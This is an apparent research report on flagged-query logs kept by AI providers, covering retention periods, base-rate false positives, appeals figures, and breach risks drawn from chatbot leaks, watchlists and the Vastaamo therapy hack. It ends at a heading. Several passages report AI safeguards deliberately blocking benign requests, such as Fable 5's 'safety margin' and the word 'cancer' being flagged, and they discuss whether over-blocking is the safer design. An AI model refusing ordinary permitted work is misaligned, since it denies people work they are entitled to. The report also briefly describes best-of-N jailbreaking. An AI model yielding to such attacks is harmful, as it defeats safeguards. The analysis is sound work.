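# The risks of keeping records of dangerous AI queries

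## What is a log of flagged queries, and how long is it kept?

A flagged-query log is an AI provider's record of conversations that may have broken its rules. The large providers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), use software to scan what users type for requests about weapons, hacking, child abuse, planned violence and other forbidden subjects. When the software or a human reviewer flags a conversation, the provider stores the flagged text with a score, the user's account details, and any decision staff made about it.

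Providers keep these records because some misuse does not show in any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the model's defences. Old records also help a provider recognise a banned user who comes back. But keeping them creates four risks. Thieves or careless staff may expose the log (breach). Courts, police or opponents in a lawsuit may force the provider to hand it over (compelled disclosure). The provider may use it for something other than its original purpose (repurposing). A person who meant no harm may be marked as a suspect (stigma). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way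 that monitoring a model's training does not. The law on such monitoring lags behind the technology.

### From query to record

Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot how long a nerve agent persists in soil. The subscriber could be a chemistry student, a novelist or someone planning an attack. OpenAI has described in some detail what happens next, and help pages from Anthropic and Google add some information. These accounts describe the process but do not list the exact fields of the stored record, so a few of the details below are inferences from what the process would need.

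Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects information about the user along with the query, whatever the user asks. This includes the user's IP address, browser type and device identifiers, the date and time of the request, and a general location worked out from the IP address. The company also holds the account's name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history.

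A classifier then reads the conversation and scores how likely it is to be of a forbidden kind. The classifier's stored output is this safety score. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools that the company uses alongside its classifiers: reasoning models, which are language models that work through a case before answering; hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known files; and blocklists. OpenAI confirms in its developer documentation that its abuse logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs together.

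A flag can take effect before any person has seen it. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. Anthropic's filters can also block a reply. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules, and less sensitive again after a period with few or no violations. To do that, Anthropic must keep some tally of violations for each account, so it probably records even flags that have no visible consequence. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters flag some conversations that are not dangerous (false positives).

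People then review some of the flags. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged message, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because the software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person intended. In the nerve-agent case, a reviewer might find ten earlier messages about a chemistry exam, or ten about a grudge against a neighbour. Either way, the reviewer examines much more than the sentence that triggered the flag. The reviewer can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. OpenAI does not say in its description whether it erases dismissed flags. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, authorised employees confirm or correct the software's classification, which adds a human verdict to the automated one. Review can also create a new record. For its most capable models, Anthropic logs every time staff access retained business data,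 and the reviewers cannot alter that log.

When OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. To recognise the person later, the company has to keep something that identifies them, such as a phone number. In its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, OpenAI promises to remove the number 30 days after a user deletes an account, unless it had disabled that account for a violation. The user can appeal against the ban. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

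The last step is deletion, which happens at different times for different parts of a record. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A score can therefore remain for five years after the text it describes is deleted. During that time, anyone who wanted to understand or contest the score would have no text to check it against.

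### How the log differs from chat history

A flagged-query log collects the queries a provider has already picked out as suspicious. A thief or an investigator who obtained one would not have to search for incriminating material, as they would in an ordinary chat history, which is mostly recipes, homework, code and letters. Each entry is also an accusation, because it records the provider's suspicion that an identifiable customer broke a rule about, say, weapons or child abuse. The suspicion stays attached to the account even if it is wrong.

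Besides a name and a payment card, the account can lead to identity documents. Anthropic asks some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona Identities, holds the images, and that Anthropic can open them through Persona's platform when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 also covers templates of facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. OpenAI sometimes asks for government ID too, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Neither company describes these documents as part of its flagged-query log, but both the documents and the log are linked to the account, so someone with access to both could match a passport photograph to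 a question about nerve agents.

Users also have less control over flagged conversations than over the rest of their history. They can delete an ordinary chat and refuse to let the provider train its models on it. But once a classifier has flagged a conversation, Anthropic may still use it for safety research and to improve its internal safety models, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

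### Retention periods

The retention period is the time a provider keeps a record before deleting it. Published periods differ between consumer products and business products, which include the API, the interface through which a company's own software sends queries to a model. Providers may also keep two stores. One holds all traffic for a few weeks so that software can search it for misuse. The other holds the conversations that the software flagged, often for much longer. Only the second store is strictly a flagged-query log, though its entries come from the first. OpenAI's "abuse monitoring logs" are a store of all traffic despite the name, since OpenAI generates them by default for every use of the API.

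Business customers can sometimes avoid both through zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing. There are exceptions. If OpenAI's software detects a possible image of child sexual abuse, the company keeps the image for manual review regardless of the contract. After written notice, it can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for specific models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and may then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. Anthropic went further in June 2026 and required at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The latest additions to the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026. Anthropic now offers some eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for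 a limited time. OpenAI believes it can serve its own most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

What Google logs on its cloud platform, formerly called Vertex AI, depends on the model and the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when a classifier detects something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. A small firm that accepted the standard online terms is not exempt. For the most powerful Anthropic and OpenAI models that it resells, Google logs every prompt and response.

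The table gives the retention periods in force in late 2026. The consumer rows for OpenAI are based on its privacy policy and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The row for Anthropic's business customers is based on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Provider and service | What the provider keeps | Published period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Flagged prompts and responses | Up to 2 years | Longer for legal duties, disputes or enforcement |
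| Anthropic, consumer plans | Safety scores of flagged chats | Up to 7 years | None stated for scores |
| Anthropic, business and API | All API prompts and responses | Up to 30 days; once flagged, 2 years for text and 7 for scores | Zero data retention by agreement; longer for legal duties or enforcement |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | All prompts and responses | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary zero retention for some customers |
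| OpenAI, ChatGPT temporary chats | A copy kept for safety | Up to 30 days | Longer for safety or legal reasons |
| OpenAI, consumer services | Banned content and data of banned accounts | No maximum stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, API | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal duties or to prevent harm; zero data retention with approval |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement exempt by default |
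| Google Cloud, "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Zero data retention for some models, with the model provider's approval |
| Google, Gemini API for developers | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | None stated |

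Anthropic has the longest fixed period for flagged text, but OpenAI may keep some flagged text longer because it sets no limit for banned content on its consumer services. OpenAI can also exceed its 30-day limit on the API when it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm, and Anthropic reserves the right to keep any chat for as long as it needs to combat violations. Companies also revise these periods. Anthropic once kept possibly violating prompts from its commercial customers for 90 days, according to its *Data input controls and audit*, and the limit is now two years.

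How long records are kept matters because it determines how many someone could steal or demand. The number held at one time equals the number added per day times the number of days each is kept. A provider that flagged 1,000 conversations a day (an invented figure) would hold 90,000 under a 90-day limit and 730,000 under a two-year limit. If it kept the scores for seven years, it would hold about 2.6 million scores.

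Users can delete only part of these records. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to remove a deleted chat from their systems within 30 days. But OpenAI lists data it may keep even after a user asks for deletion, including content or accounts it has banned, data under subpoena and a record of the deletion request. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains the same list, and neither version limits how long it may keep banned material, although Europeans have a statutory right to request erasure. Anthropic does not say outright that it keeps flagged text after a user deletes the chat, but its exception for combating violations is broad enough to allow it. Private modes do not keep a conversation out of the log either. Anthropic deletes a business user's incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them.

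### How many people this touches

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is more than sixteen times the 690,000 it banned in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

Many of those bans may have had nothing to do with dangerous questions. Anthropic also bans accounts opened from countries it does not serve and accounts that break its terms of service in other ways, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The published total is not broken down by reason, and it counts accounts rather than people, who can each open several. The only dangerous category with a separate figure on the same page is child safety, with 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

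Anthropic's report gives no figure for flags, and its total of 11.4 million bans doesn't measure the size of the flagged-query log. An account banned for its location may never have produced a flagged conversation, which would make the total too high. But a flag often leads to a warning, a blocked reply or no visible action, and those conversations can stay in the log for two years without adding to the count of bans.

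## How many people in the log meant no harm?

Most people in the log probably meant no harm, at least in the categories that providers fear most. Very few users are planning a biological attack, so even an accurate classifier will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. This is the base-rate problem, named after the base rate, which is the share of all users who are dangerous.

### The base-rate calculation

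How many flags are correct depends on three numbers: the base rate (b), the share of dangerous users whom the classifier catches (s), and the share of harmless users whom it wrongly flags (f), also called the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is:

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the dangerous users flagged, and the bottom is everyone flagged.

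Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 1,000 of them dangerous, and its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many dangerous users a real provider has. The classifier would flag 950 dangerous people. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, because the 0.1% error rate applies to almost 100 million people. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be dangerous.

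A better catch rate would hardly help, because even a perfect one would add only 50 correct flags. The false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one harmless user in 100,000, for half the flags to be correct.

Human review helps more. If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, 855 dangerous users and about 5,000 harmless ones remain, so about 15% of the upheld flags are correct. The table shows that this share depends heavily on the base rate when all other inputs stay the same.

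| Dangerous users per 100 million | Flags that are correct before review | Flags that are correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 94% |

A common offence such as fraud may belong in the bottom row. People trying to build biological weapons are probably rarer than even the top row implies. A single log can hold flags for both, so readers could infer little about any one entry from an average for the whole log.

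### What providers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures that look like false-positive rates, but each measures something a little different.

Two of Anthropic's figures concern classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a newer system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. This includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate must be lower, though probably not by much if real weapons queries are rare.

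Anthropic's 0.05% is half the 0.1% in the worked example, but Anthropic's rate is per query and the example's is per person. If every harmless query carried an independent 0.05% risk of being flagged, someone who sent 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. In practice, the errors are likely to fall mostly on certain people. A toxicologist, unlike a baker who might never set off the classifier, might do so every week and come to look like a repeat offender.

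The number of stored flags also depends on which stage of the system creates the record. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage used little compute and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful second stage. A provider that recorded everything its first stage sent on would hold about 110 records for every query it blocked.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report from July 2025, gives the precision, or share of flags that were correct, for two programs that guard against biological misuse. The first picks out conversations about biology. On a sample built to resemble real traffic, 74% of the conversations it picked were about biology. The second, a reasoning model, searches those conversations for dangerous help. It caught 84% of the dangerous examples in its test, and 65% of its flags were correct. But OpenAI had filled that test with hard cases, including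 borderline questions and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Ordinary traffic has easier cases and far fewer dangerous ones, so precision there could be quite different. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible.

Anthropic made the same choice with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the model's safeguards fire, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The safeguards cover hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.05% for weapons alone. It is also unclear how many of these events are stored as flags.

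Fable 5 blocked many harmless requests by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are likely benign. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). So Anthropic came to regard most of the biology requests it had first blocked as safe enough to answer.

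The safety margin also affects what counts as an error. When describing Fable 5.1, Anthropic defined false positives as uses the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a harmless request inside the safety margin is not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it. A published false-positive rate could therefore fall to zero while the log kept adding people who meant no harm.

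### Why the appeals figures are not error rates

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals equal 10.6% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans, but neither percentage is a classifier's error rate.

The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Users who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed bans than among bans in general. The 0.4% is probably too low, because it is accurate only if every unappealed ban was correct, and some innocent users will have moved to another chatbot instead of appealing.

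Both percentages also include bans for reasons such as location. They leave out all flags that did not lead to a ban, which people can't appeal if they never hear about them.

The outcome of an appeal doesn't settle who was right either, because Anthropic may reverse a ban out of leniency or turn down an innocent person. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed only 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%. The jump to 10.6% could mean that it made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Either way, tens of thousands of users lost their accounts in six months under bans that Anthropic later reversed.

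### Who gets flagged by mistake

The best evidence concerns people who work with or study dangerous-looking subjects. Anthropic said that after its August update, users should see fewer blocks when they interpret lab results, ask about symptoms or learn biology, and clinicians would get more help. It continued to block professional research in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Such work can understandably look dangerous. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

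Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in late June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Individual complaints suggest that some of the errors were crude. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who said that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user reported that it refused to help edit a security specialist's résumé. These anecdotes don't show how often such errors occur.

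None of the figures above are broken down by the kind of person who wrote the query, so we can only infer that the log includes harmless queries from novelists and people in distress. A thriller writer may need the same details as a poisoner, and someone in a crisis may write about violence they will never commit.

A system can correctly flag harmful content from someone who meant no harm. The evidence here comes from scans for child abuse images on other services, not from chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities. Three quarters of them had shared the images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. EFF also describes errors in identifying the content itself. Manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 of the 75 accounts that LinkedIn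 reported in the second half of 2021.

### The fathers whom Google reported

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes the best-documented case of a false flag, which also comes from photo scanning. In February 2021 Mark, a father in San Francisco, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and sore. He took photos to keep track of the problem, and his Android phone backed them up to Google. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, so his wife uploaded a few for the doctor.

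Google flagged the photographs with a tool it had built in 2018 to recognise previously unknown abuse images. Under its usual procedure, a human moderator would then have confirmed the flag. Two days after taking the pictures, Mark lost his account, and with it more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. His phone service was also with Google, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes for his other accounts. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected within days.

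Google had also reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as US law requires. Within a week of the photographs, San Francisco police had searched his data under a warrant that covered his internet searches, location history, messages and files. Mark learned of this only from a letter in December. The investigator had concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked.

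Cassio, a father in Houston, had the same experience a day after Mark. He had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request. He was buying a house, and his sudden change of email address made his mortgage broker suspicious. When a detective called him in, Cassio showed the police his messages with the paediatrician, and they quickly cleared him.

Google restored neither account, even after Mark appealed again with the police report. The company told The New York Times that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in his pictures, and that they had since found another video in his account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it probably showed a private family moment with his wife and son. In 2021 the center said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, a count that included both boys.

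When the newspaper returned to the subject in December 2022, a mother in Colorado had recovered her Google account after four months, once the reporter raised her case with the company. The fathers never got theirs back, according to Pixel Envy's blog post *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, which includes an update from the reporter. One of them retrieved some of his data because Google had given it to the police.

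These cases cannot show how often Google was wrong across the more than 600,000 reports it filed and the more than 270,000 accounts it disabled in 2021, figures given in IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). But the cases cast doubt on the worked example's assumption that reviewers throw out 95% of false flags. Reviewers can do that only if they have information the classifier lacks. The paediatrician's messages settled Cassio's case, but a moderator who sees only a photograph has no such evidence. Chatbot reviewers can read the surrounding conversation, which should help, although it seldom proves that a user is, for example, a chemist.

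### Is a flag only a reason to look?

A provider can reply that reviewers use flags only to decide where to look, not to accuse anyone. Doctors use screening tests in a similar way to decide whom to examine, and they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a serious disease. Anthropic similarly defends blocking too much on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a harmless user who is blocked merely gets an answer from a weaker model.

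That is a good argument while the flag is new and leads only to a second look or a weaker answer. Once the provider stores the flag, the argument depends partly on whether someone reviews it. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a billion queries (an invented figure) would produce 500,000 flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 years for one full-time employee. Providers may therefore leave many flags unreviewed, and keeping a flag for a year without reviewing it doesn't make it more reliable.

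The provider also has to keep the result of the review with the flag and act on it. In Mark's case, the police investigated and found no crime, but Google did not reverse its decision. EDRi's *Does Google accuse you of child abuse?*, a commentary from a European digital-rights network, cites this as evidence that human review does not reliably correct software errors.

Providers have a reason to keep mistaken flags. Anthropic says the data it retains from its most capable models will help it identify and reduce false positives. Fewer false positives would help future users, but the people already in the log benefit only if the provider also corrects their entries.

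In the worked example, deleting every flag that reviewers dismissed would shrink the log by 94%. It would remove about 95,000 harmless people, along with 95 dangerous ones whom the reviewers had wrongly cleared.

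## What happens if the log is stolen or leaked?

None of the chatbot leaks from 2025 and 2026 described below appears to have involved a log of flagged queries. Predictions about what would happen if one were stolen therefore have to rely on leaks of ordinary chatbot conversations, terrorist watchlists and therapy notes.

### Why a thief would prefer it to chat history

A stolen log of flagged queries would be easier for a blackmailer to use than ordinary chat history, because the provider has already picked out the damaging messages and attached the account details. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a leak of ordinary chat history from Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In January 2026 an independent researcher called Harry said he had been able to read 300 million messages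 from more than 25 million of the app's users. Some had asked how to kill themselves painlessly or how to make methamphetamine. Harry analysed a sample of only a million messages. A blackmailer would have had to find the damaging ones among hundreds of millions, and might then have struggled to work out who wrote them.

A flagged-query log would be a better target than the full chat history, even though language models have made it easier for thieves to sort through stolen chats. The log is much smaller, so an intruder could copy it faster and with less risk of detection. A company record that a neighbour asked a chatbot about poisons, with a score and a reviewer's decision, would also be harder to dismiss than a stranger's claim, even if the reviewer was wrong.

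### Who would want it

Extortion is the best-documented use of leaked prompts. In September 2024 a hacker broke into Muah.ai, a website where people create "uncensored" AI sexual partners. The stolen data contained 1.9 million email addresses alongside users' prompts, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether a leak includes their address. 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that many prompts described child abuse and that many of the addresses appeared to be personal accounts under real names. This is the closest known parallel to a stolen log of flagged queries, although nothing suggests that Muah.ai had flagged the prompts.

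By 11 October, there were reports of extortion attempts, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen*. It was unclear whether the extortionists were using people's actual prompts or just their email addresses. *The muah.ai data breach*, by the law firm Linklaters, cites reports that criminals asked IT staff for access to their employers' systems. A stolen flagged-query log from a provider with many business users could give criminals a way into many companies.

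An extortionist may not need to know what a person wrote. In 2015, hackers published user data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The security researcher Troy Hunt noted that merely appearing in the data could be hugely damaging, and he received dozens of copies of blackmail emails, including threats to tell the victim's friends and family. People flagged by mistake would be exposed in the same way. A toxicologist listed under "chemical weapons" would have a good explanation, but might still pay to avoid having to give it to an employer.

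A foreign intelligence service could search the log for officials, soldiers and scientists, and use an embarrassing entry to pressure one of them into cooperating. The flags for biology and hacking would help it find people with specialist skills, because classifiers often flag legitimate researchers. It could also look up its own agents' accounts to learn which ones the provider had noticed.

A stalker or an abusive former partner would search the log for one person. It could reveal that person's approximate location, phone number and perhaps a record of a crisis, which a hostile parent could use in a custody dispute. Have I Been Pwned guards against this kind of search in the Muah.ai data by letting users check only their own email address or those at a domain they control. People sharing the data on a criminal forum would have no reason to impose such a limit. The reports on Muah.ai mention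 extortion but not spies or stalkers, so the uses described for those two groups are inferred from what the data would allow.

### The harmful answers in the log

Some thieves would want the harmful material in the log rather than information about users. A provider sometimes flags a conversation only after the model has replied, so the log may contain harmful answers along with the requests that got past the model's safeguards. A thief could use the answers directly and try the requests on other companies' models.

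The danger of a leaked log spreading weapons information needs different precautions from the danger to users. If a provider removed every name, the log would lose most of its value to an extortionist, but the weapons information would still be there. Deleting the text would remove that information, but an extortionist could still use the scores and account details if the provider kept them.

Leaks have already exposed harmful output from AI systems. In 2025 Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok after users clicked "share". Some contained illicit instructions, including assassination plans, according to Daily Security Review's *Thousands of Grok AI Chats Leaked, Transcripts Indexed Publicly*. An unsecured database at GenNomis, an AI image generator, held users' prompts and the resulting images, some of which appeared to show child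 sexual abuse, according to Tom's Guide's *AI image generator’s data leak exposed thousands of prompts*. Anyone who found the database could have copied the images.

Probably only a small part of a flagged-query log would be dangerous if stolen or leaked. Many entries are false positives, and in others the provider blocked the reply. Some of the harmful answers will be wrong, or no more useful than a textbook. A request that once got past the safeguards becomes less useful when the provider fixes the weakness, although it may still work on other systems. However, an accurate answer about a weapon would be as useful to a thief in ten years as it is today. The thief could find it more easily by sorting the conversations by safety score, which is the classifier's estimate of how dangerous each one is.

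### How retention drives exposure

A longer retention period makes the log larger and gives a thief more time to reach any one record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider flags 10,000 conversations a day and faces a 1% risk each year that someone steals the whole log. The table shows how many records the log would hold under three retention periods, and the chance that a thief gets any particular record before the provider deletes it.

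| Retention period | Records held at one time | Chance that a given record is stolen before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 300,000 | 0.08% |
| 2 years | 7.3 million | 2% |
| 7 years (scores only) | 25.6 million | 7% |

A thief who got only a person's score could not quote what that person had written, but could still publish the score as an accusation if it were linked to the person's account.

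A 2025 leak shows the benefit of keeping logs only briefly. A researcher found an unprotected database belonging to Vyro AI, which makes three popular AI apps. It held 116 gigabytes of user logs, including prompts, but they covered only about two to seven days, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025). At the same rate, two years of logs would have been at least a hundred times as large.

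The Vyro leak also shows how an attacker could get around a short retention period. The database was receiving new logs in real time, so anyone who watched it for a month could have collected a month's prompts. In the invented example, an intruder who had access to a 30-day log for 120 days would collect 1.5 million records instead of 300,000. The database also contained login tokens, which keep users signed in. An attacker could have used them to open people's accounts and read older conversations.

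Retention limits have no effect on copies that have already been stolen, and they protect people only if the company actually deletes the data. Ashley Madison charged some users to erase their details, but the data hackers published in 2015 included details of people who had paid.

### Leaks of watchlists and therapy notes

Terrorist watchlists name people the authorities suspect, and a log of flagged queries similarly casts suspicion on the people in it. Two apparent leaks of American watchlists show how far copies can spread.

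In January 2023 a Swiss hacker known as maia arson crimew was browsing a search engine for exposed servers and found one belonging to CommuteAir, a regional US airline. The server contained passwords for more than 40 of the company's cloud storage areas, according to Security Boulevard's *US No-Fly List Leaked via Airline Dev Server by @_nyancrimew*. Crimew also found two files that someone at the airline had added in July 2022: the no-fly list, which names people barred from flights, and the "selectee" list, which names people selected for extra screening. Together the lists had more than 1.8 million entries.

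The no-fly file alone had over 1.5 million entries with names and birth dates, though many were aliases or misspellings. Maruccia reports in *Insecure server exposes the US government's "No Fly List"* that the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout appeared under more than 16 possible aliases. One entry had the birth date of an eight-year-old. CommuteAir confirmed that the file was a federal list from 2019 and said it had used the server for testing.

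The company took the server offline before the story was published. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, said it was investigating, and the FBI declined to answer specific questions. By then the list was about four years old. Corrections to the official list would not have changed the airline's copy, so it could still name people the government had since removed.

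Bob Diachenko, a researcher at the firm Security Discovery, found the other apparent leak on 19 July 2021. It was a database of 1.9 million records on a server with an IP address in Bahrain. The fields included names, passport numbers, citizenship, a no-fly indicator and an ID that seemed to come from the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the watchlist. Diachenko told the Department of Homeland Security the same day, but the server stayed online for about three more weeks, according to The Record's *1.9 million records from the FBI's terrorist watchlist leaked online*. Nobody has publicly established who ran the server or whether anyone else copied the data.

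The government played down the incident. *DHS Has Controls to Safeguard Watchlist Data* (DHS OIG, 2022) calls the exposure "alleged" and reports that department officials confirmed DHS was not involved. According to DHS, the screening center had reviewed the matter and dismissed the data as "old screenshots of useless information". That seems inconsistent with Diachenko's description of a searchable database with separate fields. The inspector general audited the department's own safeguards and did not determine where the records came from. Even old records, if genuine, could harm the people named in them by revealing their passport numbers and that they were suspected of terrorism.

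Neither report on the watchlists identifies anyone harmed by the exposure. The breach at the Finnish psychotherapy provider Vastaamo better shows what victims could experience, because its records contained things people had said in private.

Vastaamo held its patient records itself, in an unencrypted database, and the system's administrator account had no password. A hacker first gained access in November 2018, and the weaknesses remained until March 2019. The public learned of the theft only in October 2020, after the hacker had demanded bitcoin from the company. When Vastaamo refused to pay, the hacker published patients' notes on the dark web and wrote to the patients themselves, demanding 200 or 500 euros each. Newsday reported that, according to prosecutors, about 20 patients paid.

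The stolen database covered about 33,000 patients, and more than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. The published notes mentioned affairs, suicide attempts and paedophilic thoughts, subjects that people also raise with chatbots.

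The legal consequences did little for the patients. Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo 608,000 euros, but the company went bankrupt in 2021. It will probably never pay the fine, and its victims are unlikely to receive much compensation, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Finland*. Its former chief executive received a suspended sentence, but an appeal court acquitted him in December 2025. The courts convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the hack, which he denies. His sentence of nearly seven years stands because Finland's Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal in July 2026, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). The police then issued a wanted notice, because he had been free during the appeal and his lawyer believed he was abroad.

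A flagged-query log could combine the worst features of these records, the accusations in the watchlists and the private text in Vastaamo's notes.

### Leaks of chatbot conversations in 2025 and 2026

Most of the known chatbot leaks began with a simple mistake. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz looked for weaknesses at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat messages in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz does not mention flags or safety scores among the contents.

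Chat & Ask AI stored its users' messages on Google Firebase, which it had misconfigured. Researchers from CovertLabs also examined the app and counted over 406 million records from more than 18 million users, according to the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026). Harry counted 300 million messages and 25 million users, and the figures may differ because they measure different things. CovertLabs also found that 196 of the 198 iPhone apps it listed, most of them AI apps, had leaked user data.

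Companion apps have exposed some of the most intimate material. Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat left millions of private messages from over 400,000 users on an unprotected server, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*. In April 2026 a breach at MyLovely.AI exposed more than 100,000 users, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. Someone posted the database on a dark web forum. It held users' email addresses and 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to individual user IDs, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*.

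The most recent leaks came from companies that sit between users and model developers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, which offers access to many models. It contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access. In November Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed its second security incident. This one exposed some users' conversations with the AI assistant in the note-taking app Notion, according to Ofonagoro's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026).

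Some conversations became public without any breach. ChatGPT once had an option to make a shared chat "discoverable", and users who ticked it may not have realised that strangers could then find the chat through a search engine, according to PogoWasRight's *ChatGPT leaks*. OpenAI has since removed the option. The Grok conversations became searchable in a similar way.

None of these reports describes a flagged-query log, which is only mildly reassuring. Many of the companies were small, and some may not keep such a log. The providers with the largest logs also have much better security than a typical companion app. However, a company that lost its flagged conversations along with the rest of its data might not mention them separately, and outside researchers might not recognise them.

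### Would encryption and access limits be enough?

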